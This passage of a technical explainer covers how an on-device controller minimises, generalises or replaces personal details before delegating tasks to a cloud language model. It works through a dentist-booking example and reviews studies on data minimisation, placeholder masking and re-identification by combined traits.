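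The request already states the time coarsely, but "after work" also implies that the user has a daytime job, which the search doesn't require. "An evening this week" is enough. A cloud model might take "evening" to exclude a 5:30 p.m. appointment, so the controller adds "5 p.m. or later". If it uses the same definition for every user, the addition reveals nothing about this user.

The improvised ladder for the symptom doesn't help much. "Dental concern" adds nothing to what a search for dentists already implies, and "tooth pain" is more than the cloud model needs. The search depends on whether a clinic will see somebody at short notice, so a better rung would be "pain or another urgent problem", which covers a toothache, a swollen gum, a broken crown or a lost filling.

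| Item | Form in the payload | Why not coarser? |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | Neighbourhood and city | A list for the whole city may include too few dentists nearby |
| After work this week | An evening this week, 5 p.m. or later | The user can't attend during the day or wait until next week |
| Tooth pain | Pain or another urgent problem | Some clinics have no appointments at short notice |
| Insurance carrier | Exact name | No broader description would identify the right dentists |

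With an invented neighbourhood, city and insurer, the final message is:

> List up to ten dentists in or near Old Mill, Northport, who accept Alderway insurance, see patients with pain or another urgent problem at short notice, and have an appointment free at 5 p.m. or later this week. For each, give the address and the free evening times. Do not choose or contact a dentist, or book an appointment.

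Six of the ten items in the draft are gone, three are less specific, and one is unchanged. The controller fills in the blanks of the written subtask instead of editing the draft, so none of the draft's stray wording carries over. The message includes a request for each dentist's free times so the device can check them against the calendar. Each item is fairly coarse on its own, but the provider can still draw conclusions from the combination.

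### Asking again with more detail

A calibrated rung will sometimes fail, and the controller may then move up a rung and ask again. Seeam and colleagues argue that this is safe because refining an item step by step reveals no more of its value than sending it once at the final rung. For example, a provider that knows the neighbourhood also knows the city, so it learns nothing extra from having received the city first.

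The argument can be made exact. Let $S_k$ be the set of exact values that fit rung $k$. A provider that has seen every rung up to $K$ knows that the true value lies in all of those sets. If the sets are nested, so that each contains the next, then

$$S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_K = S_K$$

and the earlier messages add nothing. If they are not nested, the intersection can be smaller than $S_K$, and the provider learns more than the last message alone would have revealed.

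Even the fixed ladder for dates can break this condition, because some weeks span two months. Suppose the exact date is Thursday 1 October 2026, and the controller first sends "October" and then "the week of 28 September". Together, the two messages narrow the date to four days, 1 to 4 October, whereas the second alone would have left seven. A designer can fix this by splitting those weeks where the month changes.

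Ladders that a model improvises are harder to check. Suppose the local model had described the toothache as "an urgent dental problem" and, when that failed, as "tooth pain". Not every toothache is urgent, so the provider would have received two separate details about the user, and the urgency may have been the model's guess. The rung "pain or another urgent problem" avoids this because every toothache fits it. One safeguard would be to have the model write the whole ladder before anything leaves the device, then check that each rung covers every case that fits the next, more specific one. Developers could do that check in advance for common symptoms.

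A second request also reveals that the first one failed. Seeam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it doesn't expose any value beyond the final release. That is true of the item the controller refines, but the first request may have failed because of something the controller withheld. Suppose the first list contains ten suitable dentists, all free only on Tuesday and Wednesday evenings. The controller checks the calendar, finds that the user is busy on both evenings and asks again. The provider can see that the list met every stated condition, so it can guess that the user is busy then, which leaks part of the calendar even though the calendar never left the device.

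A similar problem, known as the minimality attack, arises when researchers publish tables of personal records. They often generalise the records only as far as a privacy rule requires. *Transparent Anonymization* (2010) explains how someone who knows this can work out from the published table which disease a particular person has. The local controller also follows a predictable rule, disclosing as little as will work, so its choice of rung can reveal information in the same way.

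The controller can avoid most of this by judging the first answer only against conditions in the payload. The provider could run that test itself, so it would learn nothing new about the user from a retry. If the answer passes but doesn't fit the calendar, the controller can tell the user that it found no suitable appointment and ask whether to search again. The controller should also refine only the item that caused the failure. If it makes the time more exact when the location was the problem, the final message will be more specific than necessary, even with perfectly nested ladders.

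### How much a message can lose

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li measured how much personal detail a prompt can lose before the answer gets worse. Their program could retain each detail, abstract it (turning "New York" into "a city in the U.S.") or redact it, leaving only a label for its type, such as GEOLOCATION. Unlike an ordinary redactor, the program redacted a detail only if the task could be done without it. The goal was to find the most private combination of these treatments that still gave an acceptable answer.

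Their algorithm, freeze-then-search, has two stages:

1. **Freeze.** The program takes each detail in turn, leaves all the others unchanged, and tries redacting and then abstracting it. If the answer fails both times, the program freezes that detail and always retains it.
2. **Search.** The program gives every other detail the strongest treatment that the first stage allows and tests the result. If the answer fails, it creates new versions, each of which relaxes one detail by one step, from redacted to abstracted or from abstracted to retained. It tests the most private version in the queue first and stops at the first one that passes.

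Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a request to plan a trip to San Francisco and Yosemite, with flights from Houston on 25 January and back on 28 January. Redacting either destination made the model ask for more information, so the search began with both destinations abstracted and California, Houston and the dates redacted. That version failed, and the one that eventually passed named Yosemite, abstracted San Francisco and Houston, and redacted the rest. It is unclear why an itinerary would depend on the departure city. The program judged each version of an open-ended request on a single answer, so chance may sometimes decide where the search stops.

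GPT-4o was one of two models that guided the search. It judged whether the new answer covered everything in the original answer, after the program had replaced the labels and abstractions with the real details. Zhou and colleagues checked 150 of these verdicts against human raters. GPT-4o agreed with the raters about 94% of the time when they were unanimous, but only about 69% when a 60% majority was enough. A second study found that users noticed even small reductions in the required quality, so the program accepted no loss.

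The other model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, judged which of two versions was more private and agreed with human raters on 71% of 150 test pairs. The raters often disagreed with each other, and at least 80% of them gave the same answer on only 73 of the pairs. Zhou and colleagues analyzed the best models' mistakes and found that models put too much weight on specificity, for example by treating a date as more sensitive than a name. This is a problem for any formula that treats the version with the lowest total of rungs as the most private, because people don't rank disclosures that way.

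The tests used 533 prompts from four datasets. The open-ended requests came from ShareGPT (176 prompts) and WildChat (139), and the multiple-choice questions came from MedQA (108, on medicine) and CaseHOLD (110, on law). The researchers ran the search separately for nine models, and the table shows results for five.

| Model that answers the prompt | Open-ended: redacted | Open-ended: abstracted | Open-ended: retained | Multiple-choice: redacted |
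|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 needed far less detail than the smallest model. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE needed more detail than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found something similar when it shortened prompts made up of worked examples, for reasons unrelated to privacy. Models with around 70 billion parameters produced equivalent output with up to 87% of the prompt's characters removed, and models with around 8 billion did so with about half removed. But the lowest figure, 38.4%, came from a model with 24 billion parameters.

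A local controller's calibration therefore applies to only one cloud model. A user who switches to a weaker, cheaper model may have to disclose more to get the same result. The pattern also favours delegating to a strong model, which can often infer details that a weaker one needs to have in the prompt.

### What the figures leave out

The search varied only the details that GPT-4o had identified as personal, using a fixed list of types that included names, places, times, health and finances. The rest of the wording stayed the same, so the 85.7% does not mean that GPT-5 could ignore that share of each request. The open-ended prompts were selected for containing at least three types of personal detail, so they may include more incidental details than a typical request.

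Redaction also left labels in place of the details it removed. A label such as GEOLOCATION2 still shows that the user mentioned a second place, and the model can use the label in its answer. Because the program restored the real values before the answers were judged, a letter addressed to a label could be judged as if it were addressed to the right person. The result is therefore better evidence for replacing details with labels than for deleting them.

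The multiple-choice figures are less informative. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, had answered correctly five times out of five. This ensured that any later error came from the missing details, but it also selected unusually easy questions. With GPT-5, the search redacted 95% of the health details in the medical questions without spoiling the answers. A model trained on the questions might simply recall the answers, and the researchers warn about such contamination. In Huang and colleagues' medical tests, which had no such filter, methods that dropped many of the decisive phrases made answers much less accurate. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show that a cloud model can advise on symptoms it hasn't received.

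A device couldn't run this search on a live payload without sending the provider everything before the search for the minimum began. To judge a shortened prompt, the program first needs the model's answer to the full one, and the freezing stage then resends the prompt repeatedly with only one detail hidden each time. The same procedure could be used for calibration on invented tasks. It would also handle items that depend on one another, which testing one ladder at a time can miss.

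### What models choose when asked

One shortcut is to ask a model which details the task doesn't need. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving models each prompt, its list of personal details and the available replacements, and asking for the most private combination that would preserve the quality of the answer. The table compares each model's choices on the ShareGPT prompts with what the search found for that model.

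| Model | Redacted: search | Redacted: model's choice | Abstracted: search | Abstracted: model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.9% | 13.8% | 9.9% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2% | 0.3% | 11.9% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.3% | 1.2% | 12.9% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 98.7% |

The models chose the middle option far more often than the others, even though their instructions described redaction as more protective. Compared with the search results for GPT-5, most of their choices disclosed too much, including nearly all of those on the medical questions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could not follow the output format well enough to be included.

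The models sometimes hid more than the search did and still produced an acceptable answer, so the search did not always find the minimum disclosure. The oversharing would look worse if compared with the true minimum.

These results support deciding whether an item is necessary before using a ladder to choose how specific it should be. A model that can keep, blur or remove an item may blur it as a compromise. Having it first decide whether the cloud model needs the item at all rules out that compromise. For the dental search, a model with all three options might have changed the physiotherapy to "a regular health appointment", which is less specific but just as unnecessary. The results also favour calibrated rungs over having the local model judge afresh each time, since the small models a device can run were among those that abstracted almost everything.

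### When to delete and when to generalise

Zhou and colleagues tested how well each treatment hides a detail by giving the shortened prompts to two other models, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and asking them to guess the original wording. Across the four datasets, the models recovered 5.6–14.9% of the abstracted details and 2.7–7.7% of the redacted ones. Abstraction revealed more than redaction in every dataset, and the researchers conclude that redaction should come first.

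The difference is plausible, but the comparison is confounded. The search abstracted a detail mainly when the task needed it, so the surrounding text probably contained more clues to it. The test also understates what abstraction reveals, because it counted only recovery of the original detail. In another of their examples, the Indian town of Munnar becomes "a popular hill station in South India". An attacker who can't name the town still knows roughly where the user is going. Both attackers are old models by now, and they had only the text, whereas a provider may also have an account history.

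*MINIM* counts this partial disclosure as a leak in its evaluation. When its filter replaces a sensitive value on a web page with a placeholder, Yu and colleagues still count 5% of the original's length as leaked, with a minimum of six tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Seeam and colleagues, by contrast, count a coarser form as no leak of the exact fact. The 5% is arbitrary, but zero is too low, since a neighbourhood reveals roughly where somebody lives.

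The two policies conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues' search makes no separate necessity decision, so much of what it redacts is material that Seeam and colleagues' program would already have withheld. Deleting first is right for anything the task can do without, and generalising is right for what remains, provided that a coarser form still does the job. The treatment therefore depends on what the item does in the subtask:

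- **Names of people, contact details and account numbers** should normally go. With GPT-5 answering the ShareGPT prompts, the search could redact 94% of names. A vaguer version, such as "an email address at a large provider", helps nobody.
- **Places, dates, times, ages and amounts** are the best candidates for generalising, because an approximate value is often enough. In the same test, the search could redact only 69% of places. It abstracted 18% and had to keep 13% exact.
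- **Names that act as search terms**, such as an insurer or a particular shop, have to stay exact if the subtask depends on them. Blurring them gives up some privacy and still spoils the search.
- **Health details** depend on the question. A search for a clinic needs only the type of care and how soon, but a question about what a symptom means may need the exact symptom, how long it has lasted and what makes it worse.

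*MINIM* blurs a needed item only if it is sensitive, so it doesn't make an answer worse to protect information that nobody minds sharing. But its filter scores the sensitivity of each item separately, without considering the task. It would probably score "after work" as harmless, although the phrase reveals something about the user that the search doesn't need. When a coarser form works just as well, the controller should use it whether or not the item looks sensitive.

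Sometimes the finished result must contain an exact value that the cloud model doesn't need to read, such as the recipient's name in a letter. Replacing the name with a placeholder that the device can fill in later is better than generalising it, which would spoil the letter, or deleting it, which would leave a gap.

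## Keeping exact values on the device and finishing the job there

The message to the cloud model leaves out six of the ten items in the draft, but booking a dentist still requires most of those six. After the cloud model answers, the controller uses the facts kept on the device to find a clinic near the user's house with a free appointment at the right time, and then to give that clinic a member number.

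### Checking the candidates

In the design by Seeam and colleagues, each entry in the binding table has the form

$$B[id] = \langle v, T, field \rangle$$

Here $v$ is the value, $T$ its type and $field$ the profile field it came from. An invented entry for the dental patient would be ⟨AW-4471-920, account identifier, insurance member number⟩. The field name later helps the controller put the value in the right box on a form. The calendar, the former dentist's name and the other withheld items stay in the working state.

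When the answer arrives, the controller turns it into a list of candidates and uses both stores to rank and filter them by distance, insurance plan and free times.

Each check compares a private fact with a public one, so the cloud model's answer must include the public fact. The dental message asked for each clinic's address and free evening times, but not which Alderway plans the clinic accepts. The controller should add that question, which is the same for every Alderway customer and doesn't reveal which plan the user has. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) recommends that the cloud return structured results with supporting evidence, so that the agent on the device can read and verify them reliably.

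Suppose the user has Alderway's Basic plan and only one free evening slot, Thursday at 17:30. The cloud model returns six invented clinics, all of which meet the conditions in the message:

| Clinic | Distance from home | Free evening times | Alderway plans | Result on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weir Lane | 0.4 km | Tue 18:00, Wed 17:15 | All | Discarded: no time fits |
| Mill Square | 0.7 km | Thu 17:30 | Premium only | Discarded: wrong plan |
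| Ferry Road | 1.1 km | Thu 17:30 | All | Former dentist: ask the user |
| Tanner Street | 1.5 km | Thu 17:30, Fri 17:00 | All | Best new clinic |
| Northgate | 2.3 km | Mon 18:30, Wed 18:00 | All | Discarded: no time fits |
| Castle Hill | 2.8 km | Thu 17:30 | Basic, Premium | Reserve |

The controller should calculate the distances using a map stored on the device, because asking an online map service for directions would give the home address to another company. The controller can't determine whether the user wants to return to the former dentist, so it offers Tanner Street and mentions that Ferry Road is also free.

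Two of the six clinics were unsuitable only because of the calendar, and the cloud model could have left them out if it had known about the Thursday slot. In a less lucky search, perhaps only a quarter of the clinics with evening appointments would be free at 17:30 on Thursday. A list of ten would then contain 2.5 usable clinics on average, before the insurance check, and the chance of finding none would be $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%. Withholding the slot keeps the provider from learning when the user is free. That seems worthwhile when the device can discard unsuitable clinics in a moment, but not if each candidate costs money or takes a long time to check.

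The small model on the device can reuse some of the cloud model's work. In *PriCoRec* (2026), a system for recommending advertisements, the cloud draws up a shortlist and sends a relevance score for each item. A small model on the device combines that score with private information to produce the final ranking. The dental controller could likewise have the cloud model rate how well each clinic handles urgent problems, and then account for the distance and the calendar on its own.

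In Seeam and colleagues' tests on medical bookings, leakage of sensitive profile facts fell from 17.7% to zero, which they attribute to the binding table. But they measured usefulness by whether the cloud model's answer was still actionable and how many of the original candidates it preserved. The results therefore don't show how often the device then chose the right candidate.

### Filling in the form

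Once the user agrees to Tanner Street, the controller copies the name, date of birth and member number into the clinic's booking form without involving the cloud model.

The local model doesn't need to see the values either. *AOHP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents that keeps sensitive values in a vault and gives the agent only labelled references to them, such as "home address" followed by a random identifier. The agent asks to put a reference in a particular field, and a trusted program fills in the real value if that field is approved. If an operation produces another sensitive value, the agent gets a new reference for it. Because the local model never receives a member number, it can't include one in a carelessly written payload.

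After the booking, the controller adds the outcome to its task history. The toothache and the new clinic's name could then carry over into the next payload, so the guards that kept the physiotherapy out of this search must apply to them too.

### Planning with placeholders

The dental search works because the cloud model can finish its part before the exact values matter. In other jobs, it has to plan steps that use those values. *AgBench* (2026), a test of agents on personal devices, found that local agents reduced exposure most when they could complete a task before involving the cloud. The reduction was smaller when a cloud agent directed the work, because that agent received the task files and the local agent's reports.

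Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PAAC*, let the cloud model direct the work while hiding the values from it. In their example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank, pays $1,000 in rent and wants to know what will be left. The device replaces the two amounts with the placeholders BALANCE and RENT. The cloud model can choose the next step, subtract(BALANCE, RENT), without the amounts. The device then puts the real numbers back, does the subtraction and gets $234.

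A longer task repeats this cycle:

1. The device masks the request and sends it to the cloud model.
2. The cloud model plans the next action, using placeholders.
3. The device restores the real values and runs the action.
4. The local model condenses the result into a few findings, and the device masks any private values in them before sending them back.

The cloud model can see the whole plan but not the real results, and the local model can see the real results of only the current step. The cycle ends when both models agree that the task is done, or after ten steps. The device then writes the final answer with the real values.

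*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) applies the same idea to health records. The cloud model issues a search for patient h7, and the device replaces h7 with the real identifier just before running the search.

The label must contain enough information for the cloud model to plan. *SlotGuard* (2026), which protects the records of coding agents, warns that replacing a file's location with the bare word PATH removes context the model needs to write a valid command. A task with several files needs a separate, stable label for each one.

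### Who does the masking

Small models are good at recognising that an unusual phrase is private, but bad at copying a long text without mistakes. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide the masking into three parts:

- **The local model proposes.** It reads the text and the user's privacy policy, a checklist of the kinds of information to hide. It returns a list of values with their placeholders and a masked version of the text.
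- **A check verifies.** Code puts the values back into the masked version and compares the result with the original. If they match exactly, the code accepts the whole list. If not, it keeps only the values that really occur in the original and masks the original text again itself.
- **A register substitutes and restores.** The register is a binding table that can grow during a task but never loses an entry. Ordinary code uses it for every replacement in both directions, so a value on the list stays masked even if the model overlooks it later.

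The code replaces longer values before shorter ones, because replacing "John" before "John Smith" could leave the surname exposed. When the data is already in labelled fields, as in a customer record, the code can mask it without using the model.

The check guards against garbled text, but not against poor choices about what to mask. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the question was how many bird species appear together in a video, and the register listed "bird", "highest" and "on" as private numbers. The check can accept such entries because the words occur in the text. The researchers consider masking too much the safer error, since it only makes the task harder.

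Missing a private value is worse, and nothing later in the process can correct it. If a text contains the set $S$ of sensitive values and the model finds a share $r$ of them on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{values leaked}] \ge (1 - r)\,\mathbb{E}[|S|]$$

With 20 sensitive values and $r = 0.9$, at least two reach the cloud on average, however well the system hides the other 18.

Restoring values can also go wrong because the cloud model doesn't always return the placeholders it received. In an example from *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026), a label replaced the word "Europe" and the model answered with a different label, COUNTRY NAME, which didn't correspond to any original value. *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the private table and passes a consistency check. It leaves altered or invented placeholders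 unresolved. The controller should treat an unresolved placeholder in a command as an error and not run the command.

### Why slightly altered numbers fail

Some systems hide a number by adding random noise to it under differential privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much an output can reveal about its input. The device could keep a table linking each altered number to the real one and restore the real numbers afterwards.

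This fails when the cloud model does arithmetic. Suppose the device changes Alice's balance to $1,500 and her rent to $980. The cloud model subtracts one from the other and returns $520. The device can turn 1,500 back into 1,234 and 980 back into 1,000, but 520 isn't in its table because the cloud model calculated it, so Alice gets a wrong but plausible answer. With the placeholders BALANCE and RENT, the cloud model has no numbers to subtract, so it has to leave the calculation to the device.

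Yuan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Agents working with altered numbers solved 62–70% of the problems, but only with two extra measures. The system ran every calculation twice, once with the altered numbers and once with the real ones, and its prompt included an instruction to pass the numbers to a tool without reasoning about them. Accuracy was 1–3% without the second run and 34–38% without the instruction. The same cloud model solved 86.0% when a pattern-based filter replaced the numbers with labels, and PAAC solved 99.3%. PAAC also had a local model checking each step, so the filter's 86.0% is the fairer comparison with altered numbers.

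Invented names cause less trouble because they aren't used in calculations. *CAMP* (2026) gives the cloud model made-up names, institutions and places, then swaps the real ones back into the answer. This suits a letter or a summary. In a search for a dentist, though, an invented city would be worse than a placeholder, because the cloud model would return real dentists in the wrong place and nothing would look wrong.

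### How well placeholders worked

For their main tests, Yuan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B on the device and Gemini 3 Flash in the cloud. The retail tasks come from τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles 115 customer-service requests for a shop, such as cancelling an order or arranging a return. They tested four levels of privacy. P0 hides nothing, and P1 hides private data in the shop's internal records. P2 also hides names, contact and payment details, order numbers and dates. P3 also hides prices and products.

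The table compares PAAC with Gemini 3 Flash working alone behind a pattern-based filter. Leakage is the share of policy-defined private values that remained in the text sent to the cloud.

| Privacy level | PAAC: accuracy | PAAC: leakage | Pattern-based masking: accuracy | Pattern-based masking: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 89.8% | n/a | 59.6% | n/a |
| P1 | 87.7% | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| P2 | 69.3% | 5.6% | 31.3% | 21.8% |
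| P3 | 58.5% | 16.2% | 28.4% | 51.5% |

At the strictest level, PAAC completed about twice as many tasks and leaked less than a third as much. PAPILLON, extended to use tools, leaked 95.5% at that level.

PAAC was already 30 points ahead at P0, where neither system hid anything, so its accuracy lead at P3 doesn't by itself show that its masking is better. A further test kept PAAC's arrangement of two models but replaced its masking with the pattern-based filter. Accuracy at P3 was 35.1% with the filter and 57.9% with PAAC's usual masking, so most of the advantage at P3 comes from the masking.

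PAAC still lost accuracy under strict privacy, falling 31 points between P0 and P3. Most of that drop came at P2, when names, order numbers and dates disappeared. Yuan and colleagues point out that the shop's rules tie particular values to particular actions. For example, a cloud model that receives only DATE_1 can't determine whether a return deadline has passed unless it has the device compare the dates.

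The advantage also varied between tests. On 50 airline tasks at P3, PAAC leaked 15.7% against 49.9% for the pattern-based filter, but was slightly less accurate (64.0% against 66.7%). On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the policy was to hide every named thing, including the watermelon seeds in a question about eating them, and PAAC leaked 42.0% against the filter's 6.3%. The filter is better at hiding everything of a broad, familiar kind, and the local model is better at finding private values with no standard form, such as order numbers, so a controller could use both.

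Masking also takes time. On an Apple M4 Pro, the local model took 47 seconds per airline task. The first masking step took 30 of those seconds because the request contained the customer's entire record and the model had to write most of it out again. Removing unneeded items first would leave less to mask.

### When a placeholder is enough

PAAC masks items according to the user's policy, without checking whether the task needs them. Its measure of leakage also excludes what the placeholder labels reveal. For example, a payload containing PHYSIOTHERAPY_DAY reveals that the user has physiotherapy, even with the day hidden. If the task doesn't need an item, the payload should omit its placeholder too.

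For an item that passes, the controller can check whether a placeholder would work by considering a different value of the same type. If the cloud model's correct answer would stay the same apart from the value itself, a placeholder is enough. A letter to Anna can become a letter to Peter, and the subtraction works for any balance and any rent. But a list of dentists in Northport is no use in another city, so the cloud model needs the real city name.

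Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When a system hides the places in a travel request, the cloud model can't use its knowledge of them, so PAAC depends on tools for web search, maps and flights. With a search tool, the cloud model could write a query for dentists in CITY and the device could fill in the name before running it. The search company would then receive the city's name, but the cloud provider would not unless the device returned the clinics' addresses unmasked.

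The choice depends on what the cloud model has to do with the item:

| What the cloud model does with the item | What to send | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | The physiotherapy in the dental search |
| Puts it in a text or passes it to a tool on the device | A placeholder | The recipient of a letter; a bank balance |
| Reasons about roughly where, when or how much | A coarser value | The neighbourhood; an evening this week |
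| Looks it up or matches it | The exact value | The insurance carrier |

Some items need both a placeholder and a rough figure. If a user asks whether to pay off a loan early, the cloud model can plan the calculation with the placeholders LOAN and SAVINGS, but its advice may depend on whether the savings would last one month or two years. The controller can add a rough figure, such as "savings cover about six months of expenses". Without it, the model can reach the wrong conclusion. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* describes a model that began reasoning correctly about a quantitative question and then reached the opposite conclusion because the numbers were missing.

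### When the memory is in the cloud

In the cases so far, the agent's history has stayed on the device. Many assistants keep it on a provider's servers, where an unnecessary detail can remain long after the task that exposed it. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) protects this kind of memory with placeholders. A small model on the device finds private values in each message and replaces them with labels such as EMAIL_1. The cloud stores and searches the labelled version, and the device restores the real values in the reply. The device keeps the table linking labels to values in a local database that persists across conversations.

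The user chooses how much to hide, using four levels. PL1 covers ordinary preferences and habits, which the system leaves readable. PL2 covers details that identify or locate someone, PL3 covers sensitive matters such as health and finances, and PL4 covers passwords and anything else a thief could use immediately. The levels depend on the harm a detail could do, not on the task, so "Worried about cost" would probably count as PL1 and be stored in the cloud's memory as readable text.

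Chen and colleagues tested three existing memory systems with 615 questions about invented users. They compared four treatments of PL2 to PL4 details: no protection, asterisks, numbered labels without a type (such as Mask_1), and labels with a type. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Memory system | No protection | Asterisks | Labels without a type | Labels with a type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
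| LangMem | 65.4% | 38.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.6% | 26.8% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Memobase | 38.6% | 21.6% | 33.9% | 37.9% |

Labels that named the type of value lowered accuracy by about one point. Asterisks did far worse, partly because the device couldn't turn them back into the real values, so any answer that depended on one was bound to be wrong. Comparing labels with and without a type is more informative, and suggests that naming the type adds four or five points. A memory system can find EMAIL_1 when the user asks for an email address, but Mask_1 gives it little to match with the request.

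These results depend on a detector trained for the purpose. When GPT-5.2 replaced it, accuracy with Mem0 fell to 32.2%. The best trained detector scored 86 out of 100 on the researchers' own test set and 94 on another. These scores reflect mistakes about a value's level and type as well as missed values, but some private values will still get through. In a memory system, a missed value can stay on the provider's servers and resurface in later tasks.

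With a lasting table, deleting an entry on the device makes the matching label in the cloud meaningless, even if the provider never deletes its copy. But losing the table would make part of the memory useless, and a stable label lets the provider connect everything the user has ever said about DIAGNOSIS_1. *CAMP* avoids a lasting link by discarding its table at the end of each session, so it can't be used for long-term memory. A local controller that can keep its history on the device doesn't need to accept either risk.

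## What the whole payload gives away

A payload can identify the user even when every item in it is necessary and suitably coarse, because the provider reads the items together. Suppose a user asks for a skin specialist. The payload names the city, which has 200,000 residents, and the user's insurer, which covers 10% of them. It also mentions that the user works nights, has eczema and is allergic to latex, because the search depends on when a clinic opens, what it treats and which gloves its staff wear. If 5% of residents work nights, 5% have eczema and 2% have a latex allergy, and all these traits are independent, the expected number of residents who match is

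$$200{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1$$

With the city, any one of these traits leaves at least 4,000 people. All of them together leave about one.

Since the user certainly matches, the provider should expect one other match on average. The chance that nobody else matches is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. A provider that had a list of the matching people and picked one at random would identify the user about 63% of the time.

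Making such a list would require records of who works nights and who has eczema. If the user has a named account, the provider already knows who sent the payload, and the harm comes from what the details imply together. Hospital staff often work nights and wear gloves, so night work and a latex allergy together suggest a job in a hospital, which the payload doesn't mention.

### Using the count to change the payload

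The controller can use the count to decide what to change. Removing a trait that a share $s$ of people have multiplies the count by $1/s$, so removing the rarest trait raises it most. The controller could ask which gloves each clinic uses instead of mentioning the allergy, which raises the count from 1 to 50. It could also ask for morning appointments instead of mentioning night work, which raises the count to nearly 1,000 if plenty of other people want morning appointments.

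The same calculation works for the dental message. Suppose Old Mill has 10,000 residents, Alderway insures 10% of them, 1% have an urgent dental problem in a given week, and half can only see a dentist in the evening. About five people match. But no public record shows who had an urgent dental problem that week, and the problem will soon be over. Without that detail, about 500 people match. A controller meant to prevent identification should give most weight to lasting traits and to traits that somebody could look up.

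### How often combinations leak

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check rewritten queries from DelegateCI-Bench, their labelled benchmark, for four kinds of leak. A direct leak repeats a sensitive detail almost word for word, and a semantic leak paraphrases it. An inferential leak lets a reader work out a detail the query doesn't state. In a combination leak, several harmless clues together narrow the user or the situation to a small identifiable group. The table shows the share of rewrites with each kind.

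| Method | Direct | Semantic | Inferential | Combination | At least one kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 51.8% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 34.6% | 86.2% |
| PAPILLON | 15.8% | 4.2% | 12.8% | 50.8% | 76.4% |
| PUFT | 21.0% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 39.2% | 70.4% |
| Trained rewriter | 23.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% | 39.6% | 68.4% |

When Huang and colleagues checked for each labelled detail separately, the trained rewriter leaked in fewer than a tenth of samples, but the judge found a leak in 68.4% of its rewrites, most often through a combination of details. PAPILLON had the fewest direct leaks and the most combination leaks, which suggests that heavy paraphrasing removes the original wording but leaves the combination of facts intact.

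Huang and colleagues write that their trained rewriter has the lowest rate of direct and semantic leaks combined, but in their own table the two rates add up to 25.2% for the rewriter and 20.0% for PAPILLON. Counting any rewrites with both kinds only once wouldn't change the order, because the trained rewriter's direct leaks alone come to 23.0%. The trained rewriter does have the lowest share of rewrites with any leak, and the lowest share with two or more kinds (4.2%).

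The absolute figures are uncertain because they come from one small model's judgements. Some combination leaks may also be unavoidable. For example, a medical question has to include the symptoms, which together may point to a single patient. The judge also scored each rewrite from 0 to 1 for usefulness and for re-identification risk. Only 11.2% of the trained rewriter's outputs scored above 0.7 for usefulness and no more than 0.5 for risk.

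The rewriter's training didn't penalize combinations of details, because its score treats each detail separately. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is weak against inference and the linking of several queries.

### Estimating the count automatically

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, tried to make the count part of how a local model rewrites queries. They use *k-anonymity*, where $k$ is the number of people in a population who share a given set of traits. Their estimator is a cheaper version of BRANCH, a method from *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025), which proposes showing users this number in the way that websites show the strength of a password. It works in four steps:

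1. A language model lists the personal details in the text that official statistics could cover, such as a job, a city or a pregnancy.
2. It puts them in order, so that each detail comes after those it depends on.
3. For each detail, GPT-5-mini estimates either the size of a population or the share of people who have that trait, given the earlier ones.
4. The program multiplies the population by the shares.

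For a population of $N$ and traits $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the full calculation is

$$k = N \cdot P(a_1) \cdot P(a_2 \mid a_1) \cdots P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Using the conditional shares avoids assuming, as the skin-clinic example did, that the traits are independent. If 10% of people with eczema had a latex allergy, instead of 2%, five residents would match. In one example from Li and colleagues, the program estimates what share of 25-year-old women in New York City are software engineers, rather than the share in the whole population.

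To save model calls, the program treats some traits as independent anyway. Li and colleagues accept this because it often makes $k$ too low, which errs on the side of privacy. But it makes $k$ too high when traits seldom occur together. For example, if the insurer covered mostly retired people, very few of its customers would work nights.

They converted $k$ to a logarithmic score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log_2 k}{\log_2 400{,}000{,}000}$$

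The 400 million is their figure for the number of English speakers, which the program uses when the text has too little information to estimate a population. A single match scores 0, a thousand matches score 0.35, and 100,000 score 0.58.

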